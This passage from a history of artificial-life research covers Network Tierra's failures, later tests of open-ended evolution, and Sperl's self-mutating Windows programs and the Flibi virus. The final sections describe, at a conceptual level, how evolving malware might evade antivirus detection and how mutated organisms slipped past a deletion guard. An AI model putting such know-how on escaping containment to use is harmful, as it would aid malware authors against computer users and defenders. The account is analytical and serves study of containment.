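A fault could turn a node into what Hart called a "tar pit." When more than about 76 messages were waiting, the operating system stopped notifying Tierra of new ones, and Tierra never collected them. The node could still send messages but not receive them. Organisms that tried to move there died in the queue, so after the next apocalypse none arrived to repopulate the soup.

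The apocalypse made matters worse because it filled the soup with random code and left one processor running so that the node could go on reporting its speed. One of the 64 instructions in the network version of the language sent a TPing request, so on average one in every 64 instructions the processor executed sent a message. In the case Ray followed most closely, messages stopped arriving about 52 hours into the run, and an apocalypse emptied the node some thirteen minutes later. The node then sent bursts of useless requests for nearly a day. The bursts ended only because Tierra removed any node that had been silent for 24 hours from its list, which eventually left this node with no other nodes to contact.

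No organism had escaped or evolved a way to attack the network. The organisms on the node were dead. The containment design had worked as Ray intended, but it did nothing to prevent random code from flooding a network with permitted messages.

The team repaired the fault and removed the TPing request from the organisms' language. Organisms no longer needed it because each node now refreshed the records itself. A higher penalty for using TPing had not stopped mutants from causing bursts of requests, but removing the instruction made it impossible for them to use it. In the next run, the bursts were much smaller, and even a node full of random code sent very little.

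Other bursts came from migration. In one, a node's outgoing traffic rose from about 2,000 to almost 20,000 bytes a second for three hours as more organisms left it. Ray wondered whether some mutants did nothing but travel. Such an organism would leave each node as soon as it arrived, before the reaper could kill it, and would in effect live in the network between the machines. To test this, he wrote a sixteen-byte program that only moved to random addresses, and put a hundred copies on each of four nodes. The extra traffic was gone in less than ten minutes. Ray concluded that these "bouncers" disappeared too quickly to explain a three-hour burst, and he did not find the real cause.

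In May 1997 Ray noticed that on eight of 29 machines, Tierra's speed doubled briefly about every 65 minutes. Erik McDermott, another researcher at ATR, was running his own calculations at the same low priority. The two programs shared the processor about equally, and Tierra sped up whenever McDermott's paused. Ray recorded this as a curiosity, but it shows a weakness in the idea of spare processor time, since time that the person at the keyboard doesn't need may still be useful to somebody else. Without Tierra, McDermott's calculations could presumably have used the whole processor.

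Someone also advised the team to replace UDP with TCP, a protocol that slows down when a network is congested. Tierra ran about 50 percent faster with TCP on thirty machines inside ATR, but about four times faster with UDP on the international network. The international comparison is imperfect, because the UDP run used 156 machines and the TCP run only 98, but it suggests that TCP would have slowed the experiment greatly.

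At the end of August 1997, Ray's team tried a full-scale test. At sites with slow connections, Tierra overloaded the lines and many messages were lost. Sites with fast connections avoided these problems, but at some of them Tierra accounted for as much as half of all traffic in and out. The team called these loads "unacceptable" and blamed them on Tierra's normal level of activity, which was already too high, rather than on the bursts.

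The problem would probably have been worse in the reserve of thousands of nodes that Ray had proposed. Every node regularly sent a TPing request to every other, so the number of requests grew with the square of the number of nodes. Each round took about 22,000 requests in a network of 150 nodes and would have taken more than two million in one of 1,500.

The team planned to give organisms separate instructions for moving within a site and between sites. All traffic between sites would pass through a server that measured and limited the total. Unlike a limit on each organism, this limit would work however many organisms there were. The plan would also have made distant nodes harder to reach, and Ray had wanted a network partly because of such differences in distance.

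### Two cell types survive

Around the end of October 1997, Hart found the most important fault in the sensory system. Each organism was supposed to start reading the list of nodes at a random point, so that different organisms would consider different nodes, but Tierra reset the random starting point to the top of the list. Since the ancestor examined only fifteen nodes, every organism saw roughly the same fifteen, even if the network had 150. Ray (1998) wrote in *Results* that they were "blind to about 90% of the net."

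The fault may have made the sensory cells harmful. If organisms everywhere compared the same fifteen nodes, they would all tend to send their offspring to the best few, which would then become crowded. An organism that moved at random could reach the other 135. Ray's earlier suggestion that the machines were too erratic to predict was premature, because his organisms had never had a fair chance to do so.

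On November 3, after Hart had corrected this and a few other faults, the team started a new run on sixty machines inside ATR. For the first time, both cell types survived prolonged evolution. Faulty sensory systems had usually disappeared within 24 hours. Ray wrote the following February that the repaired one persisted "indefinitely," though he could have observed it for at most about sixteen weeks by then.

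The bug had given Ray a useful, unplanned comparison. The ancestor had the same two cell types with and without the bug, so its sensory cells evidently survived in the bug-free run because they provided helpful information. This is good evidence that sensing can be a net benefit on a network. But the successful run used one institute's fast network, so it does not show that sensory cells would also have survived on the slow international lines that had caused so much trouble.

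The organisms kept both cell types as they continued to evolve. Ray (1998) reports in *Functional Sensory System* that each type usually had between 4 and 32 cells, whereas organisms without sensory cells had tended to reach the limit of 256. He called this a "delicate balance" but did not explain what kept the number of copying cells so low. The organisms also developed many ways of deciding where to go. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, later described this variety as a kind of natural history.

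A second run, which began on November 11, produced an organism with two copies of the gene that controlled how its cells multiplied, one used by the reproductive cells and the other by the sensory cells. Biologists think that much of the complexity of animals and plants arose this way, because after a gene is duplicated, one copy can change while the other keeps doing the original job. When Ray first recorded the duplication, the two copies were still identical, and he warned that by the next day evolution might have made his story "nonsense." By February he had seen several duplications in which the copies gradually diverged in structure and function.

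The number of cell types had not increased by then, so Ray had reached only his first milestone. In August 2000, he reported reaching the second. In some organisms, the sensory cells had split into at least two groups with different tasks, which brought the total to three cell types. Some new types had arisen through gene duplication.

Counting cell types required judgment. Ray assigned two cells to the same type if they executed the same set of instructions, but a difference of a few instructions might mean nothing. Someone had to work out what each group of cells did, and software could do only part of this. Ray gave no figures for how often a third type appeared or how long it lasted.

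He called the result the "first indication" that evolution on the network could produce the kind of increase that had led to the Cambrian explosion. The result was encouraging because evolution had added a division of labor that no one had programmed. But it was only one step, from two types to three, and an explosion would have required many more steps. The original Tierra had also made interesting progress before it stalled.

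### The end of the project

Ray's reserve never opened to the public. The undated *Network Tierra FAQ* describes the software as working but "not ready for distribution yet." In July 1999, Ray and Hart told a conference that they still had not released it because networks did not have enough capacity and the team needed a way to control who joined during testing, which Charrel's early design had lacked.

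Ray and Hart hoped to overcome both obstacles by summer 2000. They expected broadband connections to become common within a few years, and planned to follow the release with tests on thousands of machines. Their ultimate goal remained a permanent wildlife reserve. According to *Welcome to the Tierra home page*, the project had a grant for the reserve from the Rex Foundation, which is associated with the rock band the Grateful Dead.

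The same page gives March 26, 2004 as the release date of Tierra 6.02, available with or without networking. Anyone could now download the network software, but a reserve also needed someone to recruit volunteers and keep their machines connected, which Ray did not do. In *Interview with Tom Ray* (2006), Second Part To Hell, a writer of computer viruses, asked him about the results of "Tierra@Home," assuming that a large public network already existed. Ray replied that he had released the source code but had never fostered such a project, because he was "not convinced" that a very large network would produce a virtual Cambrian explosion.

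Grow by Ginkgo instead attributes the networked version's faltering to organisms that reproduced so quickly that they created "crushingly expensive bandwidth issues." Both accounts can be right if they refer to different times. Traffic had forced the team to redesign the network in 1997 and was still delaying the release in 1999. By 2006, faster connections had become common and the software was available, so Ray's doubts better explain why he did not try again. The magazine's account of the traffic is also too simple. Rapid reproduction caused congestion only because organisms sent their offspring to other machines, and some of the worst bursts came from a node where every organism had died.

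Ray told the interviewer that Network Tierra "was not about scale." He had wanted to build a system already on the threshold of an explosion, so he had started with two cell types. This is only partly consistent with his 1995 proposal, in which the size of the habitat was one of the main reasons for using thousands of machines.

Ray had also become less certain that computers were a better medium for evolution than carbon chemistry. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* (1998), he allowed that the digital medium might be poorer and never able to support evolution as rich as that on Earth. In 2000 he compared evolution to an artist who might excel at oil painting but fail at stone sculpture. He still believed the possibilities justified "a serious and sustained effort."

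No one seems to have announced an end to the project. *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications* lists new papers on Network Tierra until about 2001. Ray then worked with Ivan Tanev and others on evolving the movements of snake-like robots, and by 2006 he was studying how drugs affect the mind. He returned to the original questions at least once, in a 2010 paper with Jie Shao on how predation maintains species diversity in Tierra.

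## The search for open-ended evolution in closed systems since 1997

Ray had turned to a network because evolution in Tierra stalled on a single machine. Since 1997, most researchers who share his interest in open-ended evolution have used closed systems, in which organisms run only on machines or in programs that the researchers control, and have tried to find out what Tierra lacked. If a closed system could supply it, the main scientific reason for an open network would disappear. The researchers first needed a way to tell whether evolution had stopped, because a population can keep producing new mutants indefinitely even if none of them matter.

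### Counting what persists

The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed measuring how long inherited traits and lineages last, since a useful innovation should persist. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) attaches a counter to each "component" of an evolving system, which might be a gene, a whole genome or a family of species. The counter *a*ᵢ(*t*) is the number of time steps component *i* has existed by time *t*, and it is dropped if the component dies out. The diversity, *D*(*t*), is the number of components present. The total activity, *A*(*t*) = Σ*a*ᵢ(*t*), is the sum of their counters, and the mean activity is *A*(*t*)/*D*(*t*). If a population contains three genotypes that have existed for 10, 40 and 100 steps, its diversity is 3, its total activity is 150 and its mean activity is 50.

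A component can also persist by luck, so Bedau and his colleagues run a "neutral shadow" beside the real system. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the real system, the software picks an organism at random to reproduce or die in the shadow, so usefulness cannot help anything survive there. The comparison is needed because, when mutation is almost absent, one genotype fills the population and its counter keeps climbing although nothing is adapting. The same happens in the shadow, so subtracting the shadow's count from the real one leaves zero. The shadow also shows how high a counter must climb before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. "New activity" measures the components that have just passed that level.

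Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity stays positive and total activity keeps growing. Growth here means that, in the long run, a quantity rises at least in proportion to time, so a system whose diversity rose forever, but more and more slowly, would count as bounded.

Bedau and colleagues applied the measure to two catalogs of fossils from the Cambrian explosion onward, one of 7,111 families of all kinds and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity kept growing despite mass extinctions, new families kept appearing, and mean activity leveled off, so they classified evolution on Earth as unbounded. They had no shadow for the fossils and assumed that any family that left a trace must have been well adapted. They acknowledged that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

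They then tested Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. They varied the mutation rate, how often agents interacted and the resources agents needed to stay alive. Echo showed either no adaptive activity or a bounded amount, and its diversity always leveled off. A related study, *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1998), found that total activity rose in the fossil record but not in two artificial models, one of them a population of self-copying programs much like Tierra's. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Bedau also applied the measure to Tierra, which also failed the test.

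Bedau and his colleagues suspected that no artificial system yet built was unbounded, but they thought internet traffic might be. This seems to support Ray's plan. However, internet traffic keeps changing because people invent new things to send, and Ray's organisms could have sensed those inventions only as changes in speed and crowding.

### Longer programs that were no more complex

Ray most wanted to see an increase in complexity, which is distinct from persistence. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's organisms directly. He defined it by how many other programs would behave in the same way. If a share *d* of all programs of a given length behave like a particular organism, its complexity is −log₃₂ *d*. The logarithm is base 32 because Tierra's language has 32 instructions. Padding a program with instructions that don't affect its behavior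 doesn't make it more complex by this measure. For example, if 20 of an organism's 80 instructions could be anything without affecting what it does, then 32²⁰ of the 32⁸⁰ possible programs are equivalent to it, and its complexity is 60 instructions.

Standish pitted organisms that had evolved in a long run against each other in pairs to decide which behaved alike. He treated organisms with the same results as one type, which left 26 types. He could not check every possible variant of each type, so he examined variants about two mutations away and estimated the rest by sampling. This still took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many processors.

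In a run of six billion instructions, Standish gave each organism processor time in proportion to its length. Within 1.4 billion instructions, some organisms had grown from 80 instructions to 526, but their complexity did not rise. The original 80-instruction type had a complexity of about 70, the highest of the 26 types measured. A 397-instruction type that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions had a complexity of only about 34, so most of its code could have changed without making a difference.

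Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long and that useful code might take much longer to accumulate in the padding. His tournaments also involved only two organisms at a time, while some relationships in Tierra involve three. He thought the pairwise results would still show traces of these. Even with these limits, the result is the clearest evidence that removing the penalty on length did not solve Tierra's problem.

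Standish thought that Tierra's organisms soon exhausted the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. He contrasted Ray's remedy, which was to look for natural complexity on the internet, with that of Adami's group, which was to add complexity by hand through the tasks that Avida rewards.

### Varying the environment in Avida

With Avida, researchers could test Ray's premise about variety without a network. In *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, Ofria, Adami and colleagues asked whether a more complex environment encourages a division of labor between an organism's parallel processes, which Ray's team had struggled to preserve on the network. The ancestral organism ran as a single process, but its language included an instruction that could start a second one.

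They set up three environments. The first rewarded only fast copying, the second also rewarded 12 logical operations, and the third rewarded 80. They ran each setup 200 times with 3,600 organisms for about 9,000 generations, which took some 20 hours on a desktop processor of the time. They also ran the same environments with organisms that could have only one process.

Most populations in the richest environment began using a second process early on. At first both processes usually ran the same code in step, so the organism did a task twice and earned a small bonus. Later the two processes diverged. In one evolved organism of 99 instructions, one process copied the genome while the other ran a loop ten times, using the results of each pass to compute something different on the next. The ancestor had not been written with this division of labor, whereas Ray had started with two cell types.

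Ofria and his colleagues measured divergence by comparing how often each process executed each instruction. The measure is 0 if the counts match for every instruction and 1 if the processes execute no instructions in common. Average divergence was highest in the environment with 80 rewards and lowest in the one with none. The distance between the processes as they moved through the genome followed the same pattern. A cruder measure, the share of instructions on which the counts differed at all, averaged about half and did not differ clearly between environments.

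These results support Ray's belief that organisms need a varied environment to evolve specialized parts. They also match his experience that sensory cells survived only once they provided useful information. But the variety in Avida came from a list of tasks on one computer. The experiment did not test the other half of Ray's premise, the size of the habitat, because every population had the same number of organisms.

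The experiment also gives reason to doubt that specialization leads toward greater complexity. Populations that could use two processes adapted more slowly than those limited to one, and their genomes were about 40 percent shorter. The two processes often used the same stretch of code for different purposes, so a mutation there had to suit both. In *Evolution of Genetic Organization in Digital Organisms*, Ofria and Adami found that shared code tolerated only 53 to 56 percent as many harmless mutations as code used by a single process. Ray had treated the number of cell types as his sign of progress, but in Avida an organism could gain a new kind of process while becoming harder to improve.

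Avida's tasks are limited because someone has to write them. Once a population has mastered them all, the environment can only reward organisms for doing the same tasks faster. The internet appealed to Ray because nobody would have to write tasks for it.

A rich environment is not enough either. In *EvoCraft*, Grbic, Palm and colleagues (2020) connected evolutionary software to the computer game Minecraft, whose players have built moving robots and a working word processor out of its blocks. Evolution could grow a structure toward a target, but it failed to produce even a simple machine that moves, probably because a half-built one doesn't move at all, so the intermediate steps earn no reward.

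### What a larger world adds

The best evidence on size comes from Geb, a system by the computer scientist Alastair Channon. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes a flat world of 20 by 20 squares that holds at most 400 agents. Each agent has a small neural network that grows according to the agent's genes and receives signals from its neighbors' networks. The agents can turn, move, mate and kill. Geb does not score them on any task, so whether a behavior succeeds depends on the other agents, much as Ray had hoped it would on the internet.

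In a typical run of six million time steps and more than 580 million births, Geb passed the test set by Bedau and his colleagues. Channon reports that it was the first artificial system to do so. Diversity stayed bounded because the world was small, but useful genes persisted for longer and longer, and new ones kept appearing. Three of the twenty runs went wrong. In two the population almost died out, and in the third a mutation left agents that only turned and tried to kill.

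Channon then worried that the test's shadow population drifts away from the real one over time, making the comparison unreliable. He reset the shadow to match the real population at regular intervals, and Geb still passed. The agents' achievements are harder to judge, because although Channon could identify following, fighting, fleeing and mimicry, he could not understand many of the later networks. A world of 400 agents can evidently pass the test without anything like a Cambrian explosion, so passing is weaker evidence of open-ended evolution than Bedau and his colleagues had hoped.

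In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon later enlarged the world and measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes that helped build its neural network. He tried worlds from 10 to 80 squares across and neuron limits from 20 to 160 per network, with 20 runs for each combination. When he raised only one limit, complexity rose a little and leveled off. When he raised both together, it kept rising as far as he could test, with the longest runs taking years of computing.

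But it rose only logarithmically, so each doubling of the limits added roughly the same amount. If Ray's reserve had followed this rule, expanding from one computer to a thousand would have added that amount about ten times, since a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Even that would have required the organisms' capacity to grow along with the network. Geb is a single system and Tierra might behave differently, but the result agrees with Ray's suspicion that size alone would not be enough. Channon concluded that evolving anything comparable to nature in a reasonable time would almost certainly require faster growth. In 2024 an *Editorial Introduction* by Channon and colleagues still described this as the most significant challenge in the field.

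Other systems have done less well. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied Channon's version of the test to a simulation of agents that eat one another on a 50-by-50 grid. Total activity seemed to grow steadily in 8 of 20 runs, leveled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. After they subtracted the shadow's activity, none of the runs passed. They judged the curves by eye. They tracked genes, and thought that tracking species might give a different answer. They wrote that no artificial system seems to have reached the open-endedness of life on Earth.

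*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that the field still has no consensus definition of open-ended evolution and that some measures of it make sense only in Avida. *Creativity in Evolution* argues that designers had thought hard about how organisms reproduce but had said little about how to build an environment or how organisms should be able to interact in it. Designers who move organisms to a network must still decide what the organisms can sense and do there.

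### The web as an audience

Meanwhile, other artificial-life projects used the internet, but seldom as a habitat for digital organisms. *WebAL Comes of Age*, by Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues, surveyed web-based projects from 1994 to 2015. Most of these projects used the web to reach people, who designed organisms, watched them or chose which ones would reproduce.

The earliest of these projects was International Interactive Genetic Art, which Michael Witbrock and Scott Neil-Reilly created in 1994. A program generated pictures, visitors to a website rated them, and the average rating determined which pictures had offspring. A second version ran for nearly 4,000 generations of ten pictures each. This was selective breeding by a very large number of people, so it did not test Ray's idea that natural selection would go further without human breeders.

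TechnoSphere, which the artist Jane Prophet and Gordon Shelley launched in 1995, looked more like a wildlife reserve. Visitors assembled creatures from a limited set of body parts and released them into a simulated landscape, where they met other people's creatures. The makers received news by e-mail and could ask for "postcards" showing how their creatures were doing. The population peaked at 90,000 in 1996. But all the creatures lived on the project's server, which sent only messages and pictures to the public.

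Pfeiffer, from 2001, came closer to letting organisms travel. *Artificial Life and the Web* (Taylor, 2014) describes how Pfeiffer evolved branching patterns inside a visitor's web browser, which stored the survivors between visits. If a visitor saved a favorite, the browser also sent it to a central server, which could pass it to other people. The patterns moved between computers, but only as data and only after a person had chosen them.

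These projects avoided most of the problems that had troubled Network Tierra. Visitors knew they were taking part and could close the page when they lost interest. The organisms could not migrate by themselves, so they did not generate migration traffic. The projects also heeded, deliberately or not, Langton's 1990 warning that attempts to create artificial life "may have devastating consequences in the real world" if researchers let their creations escape into computer networks.

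In 1995, Filippo Menczer and colleagues proposed software agents that, unlike Ray's organisms, would have to deal with what people had written on the web. The agents searched for documents that matched a user's query, gained energy when they found some, and reproduced if they had enough. But the researchers tested them on only 116 linked pages, not on the live web. In 2014 Taylor still thought that agents evolving freely online could be "explored and exploited much more thoroughly." His surveys may have discouraged readers a little more than they should have, because they state that Network Tierra never evolved an additional cell type, although Ray had reported one in 2000.

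### Experiments of 2025 and 2026

Recent work departs from two of Ray's assumptions, that a hand-written ancestor is necessary and that mutation is random. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which self-copying programs arose from random ones. The programs used variants of a very small programming language and interacted without any goal or score. Replication appeared because a program that happened to copy itself onto others became more common.

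In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) began with random 32-byte programs in the machine language of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The programs evolved to copy themselves and solve mathematical problems at the same time. When the researchers divided the population among connected groups with different problems, solutions to the easy problems became stepping stones to harder ones. Ray expected this kind of benefit from a varied and partly divided habitat, and the researchers obtained it in a closed system.

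The choice of the Z80's language also matters for containment. The Z80 is a real processor, so programs that evolve in its language could run outside the experiment, unlike Tierra's. Few computers use the Z80 today, but the result suggests that the brittleness of ordinary machine code is a less dependable safeguard than it seemed in 1990.

*Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes random programs that used energy from one limited supply for every action, including copying. Self-copying programs appeared and came to interact in ways that did not destroy their neighbors, even when they had to solve tasks together to get their energy. If programs can evolve to leave their neighbors intact, designers may not always have to protect them, as Ray did with write protection.

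*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mutate programs for the game Core War. A program, or "warrior," wins by making its opponents crash, often by writing an invalid instruction where they are about to execute. Given a short manual for the game, the language model rewrote existing warriors in ways that might improve them. The software tested the results and kept the best warrior of each behavioral kind, so that one early success would not crowd out everything else. In each round, the new champion had to do well against all the previous champions.

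The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with one another. Ray had expected such evolutionary races to produce complexity. After a single round, the warriors from many separate runs could together defeat or match 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but any one of them defeated only about 28 percent. Over further rounds, individual warriors got better at fighting human-written opponents they had never met.

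The warriors also became more alike. Separate runs converged on similar behavior, as insects and mammals separately evolved eyes. This is impressive as problem solving, but it is nearly the opposite of the growing variety Ray was looking for. The experiment's design contributes to the convergence, because each new champion is a smaller share of the opposition than the last, so the challenge changes less and less. The experiment also selects warriors by their scores, as a breeder would, instead of leaving them to reproduce by themselves.

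Kumar and his colleagues deliberately kept the experiment closed. They expect language-model systems in the real world to start competing and adapting to each other, and they wanted to study this first where researchers have full control. Core War suits this purpose because its warriors run only inside a simulated computer, as Tierra's organisms did. The language model that writes the warriors runs outside the simulator, but in this experiment it supplied only text. The bigger difference from Tierra is that a language model can change code while breaking it much less often than random mutation does. Kumar and his colleagues note that a model's knowledge of code can speed up a search by orders of magnitude where most random changes are useless. Most random changes to ordinary software are useless too, so language models could also help it evolve.

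### Whether an open network is still needed

No closed system has yet produced the open-ended evolution that Ray wanted, so his question remains open. Lack of space does not appear to explain the failures, because an ordinary laptop now has many times the memory that he thought a minimal community would need. The progress researchers have made has come from giving organisms more kinds of problem, better ways to interact or more capacity of their own. Researchers can make all these changes on their own machines, where they can also repeat a run and change one condition at a time. Ray's team could not easily do this on a network whose speed and membership kept changing.

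The best remaining argument for using the internet is that it contains more variety than any designer could write into a list of tasks, but digital organisms can be exposed to that variety without being released. Taylor describes a 2012 experiment in which Joshua Auerbach evolved pictures and had his software submit them to Google's image search. Pictures that resembled many others on the web scored higher, so the web's contents influenced evolution while the organisms stayed in Auerbach's program.

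A search engine or a stored copy of the web does not react to organisms as people and other programs would. If open-ended evolution depends on such reactions, a closed system may never be enough. But Ray's reserve could not have provided those reactions either, because its organisms could affect only one another and the load on the network. Researchers would have to let organisms act on the world outside, which would remove the containment that made his proposal defensible. None of these experiments shows that this would produce open-ended evolution, and together they make the scientific case for a release weaker than it was in 1995.

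## Evolving programs outside a virtual machine, 2008–2011

Most researchers who studied open-ended evolution in closed systems kept Tierra's main safeguard, a language that no ordinary computer can run. One small line of work gave it up, beginning with a warning about malware, software that harms people or uses their computers without permission. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, first presented at a security conference in 2008, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) asked what would happen if malware could evolve by natural selection. Ször worked for the antivirus company Symantec, and Adami's group had developed Avida.

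Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and two colleagues knew, people had designed all of them. The three agreed with Spafford that no virus had evolved new functions, but thought he had dismissed the possibility too quickly.

### The forecast of 2008

Useful mutations are rare, so a lineage usually has to survive many useless ones first. It can do this only if a fair share of mutations are neutral, meaning they neither help nor harm. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the ideal share at 10 to 40 percent, citing an earlier study of artificial machine languages. They thought that only a fraction of a percent of mutations were neutral in the machine code of x86 processors, which run most personal computers.

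The difference grows with every mutation. If 30 percent of mutations are harmless, about one lineage in 37 will survive three in a row, compared with about one in eight million if only half a percent are harmless.

A programmer could get around this by inventing a more tolerant language, as Ray had done, but Iliopoulos and colleagues considered that a daunting task for malware. They thought it more practical for a virus to pick up working code from other software on the same computer, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another. Code that already works is less likely to break the virus than a random change is, and it might occasionally be useful.

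They expected such malware to be hard to detect. Antivirus software looks for known stretches of code or for suspicious behavior. A virus that changes only its appearance can escape the first method, but once defenders can recognize its behavior, they can catch every copy. If the copies also differed in behavior, some might survive and multiply. Antivirus companies also try hard to avoid flagging legitimate programs, so selection would tend to favor malware that behaved like those programs.

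Iliopoulos and colleagues overstated their argument by calling it a "theoretical proof." They described a virus with an added function that acquires other functions, and listed cases in which accidental changes had helped existing viruses. They did not build such a virus or estimate how often borrowed code would be useful.

Iliopoulos and colleagues' argument about speed is also incomplete. In a long laboratory experiment, bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they calculated that malware could go through as many generations in weeks at most. A program can copy itself that quickly on one computer, but a virus also has to reach new computers, which takes longer. Thousands of generations on a single machine would also probably attract its owner's attention.

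In the paper's abstract, Iliopoulos and colleagues predicted that behavior-based detection "would quickly become ineffective" against evolving malware. They were more cautious in the conclusion, where they said they did not know whether a defense would be possible but that evolving viruses might share features defenders could learn to recognize. They also thought evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology.

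### Organisms for an ordinary computer

Thomas Sperl tried the approach that Iliopoulos and colleagues had considered daunting. In *Taking the redpill* (2010), he set out to make programs that could evolve on an ordinary Windows computer. He wrote his organisms in a language he designed, and each carried a small translator that turned this language into x86 machine code whenever the organism ran. He compared this translation to the way a cell translates its genes into proteins.

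Sperl borrowed the general principles of his language from Tierra and Avida. The language avoided fixed addresses and kept operations separate from the values they act on, so that a change to one was less likely to make the other meaningless. He also gave many instructions several equivalent codes. The genetic code has the same kind of redundancy, which is why some mutations in DNA don't change the protein.

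The translator removed Tierra's main safeguard, since Sperl's organisms carried everything they needed to run on a Windows machine. Ray's argument for containment did not cover programs that other people might write.

In the experiments, an organism copied its own file into the same folder under a random name, then ran the copy. Each organism could have five offspring. Computers hardly ever make mistakes when copying files, so the organisms also contained code that made random changes to their offspring.

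This arrangement failed in the first long run. When Sperl stopped it after hundreds of generations, all the organisms he examined were identical. In one organism, a mutation had disabled the code that caused mutations. Its descendants had taken over because they no longer produced defective offspring. Askenazi's self-destruct code had disappeared from Tierra for a similar reason. Ray had avoided the problem by putting mutation in the Tierra program, where organisms could not switch it off.

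Sperl then wrote a program that searched for clones and deleted them some of the time. In the next run, which he estimated at 400 to 600 generations, a sample of 100 organisms differed from the ancestor by an average of 192 mutations. He traced the effects of two of these mutations. One had no effect on the organism's behavior, and the other allowed three more characters in the random file names. Sperl acknowledged that selection was weak in these experiments and that most of the surviving mutations were neutral. He did not show that the populations had adapted.

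### How much mutation the programs tolerated

Sperl's main result was a comparison with a 2005 program that mutated its own x86 code directly. Both programs' files contained unused bytes, where mutations do no harm. Mutations therefore accumulated there at the rate they would have in the working code if none had been fatal. If working code has 40 percent as many mutations per byte as the unused parts, about 40 percent of the mutations that occur in it are survivable.

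By this measure, Sperl's language tolerated 42 percent of mutations and the x86 code 11.5 percent, so his language was almost four times as robust. But his calculation used 0.092 mutations per unused byte in his own organisms, although he had counted 0.062. With the lower number, his language would have tolerated about 63 percent of mutations, more than five times as many as x86 code.

The evidence is also thin, as Sperl acknowledged. His estimate for x86 code rests on only ten mutations in one program. It is far higher than the fraction of a percent that Iliopoulos and colleagues gave, probably in part because Sperl counted only mutations that had become fairly common. His experiment is reasonable evidence that a more tolerant language can work on an ordinary computer, but it does not show exactly how much more tolerant his language was.

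Ray had considered the virtual machine a protection for everyone else. Sperl wrote about it as a restriction on the organisms, and was delighted that his were no longer "trapped in virtual systems." He also knew that others could use his method. In the same paper's section on malware, he notes that antivirus software would provide the selection that his experiments lacked.

### Precautions and the question of a release

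Sperl's precautions mainly kept his computer working. He wrote several "guard" programs that closed error messages, stopped endless loops and deleted old files. If more than 350 programs were running at once, a guard stopped three-quarters of them. Another program let him kill as much of the population as he liked. He strongly advised anyone who repeated the experiment to use the guards.

Neither of Sperl's papers mentions disconnecting the computer from a network or asking anyone to review the experiment beforehand. The organisms in the first paper copied themselves only within one folder and had no function for reaching other computers, which made an escape unlikely. *Imitation of Life* (Sperl, 2011) describes changing the design so that mutations could more easily call other Windows functions. Sperl wanted his organisms to be able to discover new things to do, but the change weakened a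 second of Tierra's safeguards, its limited set of instructions.

The second paper also reports that one of the guards failed. About seven and a half hours into a twelve-hour run, a mutation allowed some organisms to largely avoid the program that deleted clones. Sperl took this as a sign that artificial organisms could get past controls very quickly. He had not worked out how the mutation did it, and his guard was much simpler than commercial antivirus software. Still, the result resembles Ofria's experience with organisms that "played dead," and it suggests that a control that kills only some organisms can itself become a source of selection.

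Sperl writes that Peter Ferrie, a virus analyst at Microsoft, had examined his "proof-of-concept organism" in detail. *Flibi night* (Ferrie, 2011) describes a virus called Flibi that went further than the organisms in Sperl's experiments. It could copy itself to other drives, including removable ones, and set itself to run whenever the computer started. Ferrie distinguishes a "preview version" from a "release version" but does not name the virus's author. In November 2011, *Flibi* (Ferrie, 2011) reported that a new version "has been released," but did not explain how.

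Neither Sperl nor Ferrie reports a Flibi infection. Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (2011), a register of viruses that specialists had confirmed on users' computers, had 533 entries in its main list for March, and none was named Flibi. This is weak evidence that Flibi was not spreading, because the list covers only one month and many of its entries have generic names that could include a little-known virus. The sources show that someone built a version able to spread between drives, but not that it ever spread among the public.

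### Surviving outside the laboratory

To evolve in the wild, Flibi would have had to withstand losses to users and antivirus software as well as to mutation. If an organism has three offspring and 40 percent of them still work after mutation, an average of 1.2 are left and the population grows. If antivirus software then catches a quarter of the working offspring, the average falls to 0.9 and the population dies out. A virus that made three perfect copies of itself could lose more than half of them and still spread.

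Flibi's mutations were often fatal because they could damage the parts of the file that Windows needs to run it. Ferrie thought that the virus's "biggest challenge is simply to survive," and he expected that good antivirus software could wipe it out before it had changed beyond recognition. He also expected repeated deletions to produce a virus that only copied itself to one place and waited for a user to start it again. Tierra's organisms had shrunk in much the same way when selection favored short programs.

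The translator was another weakness. It had to be ordinary machine code, so it remained brittle, and defenders could look for it. By November, Ferrie thought the new version might be difficult to stop but had a "soft underbelly" that defenders could learn to attack.

Sperl was more optimistic about his organisms' chances. He expected attentive users and antivirus software to act as natural enemies, and thought the software might speed up evolution as a side effect. He doubted that any existing detection method would work against organisms that had changed a great deal, and concluded that they could now "enjoy their new freedom." But selection speeds up adaptation only if some organisms survive it. Ferrie's doubts are better founded, at least for the first version, because Sperl had tested his organisms against guards he wrote himself.

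### Viruses that changed by accident

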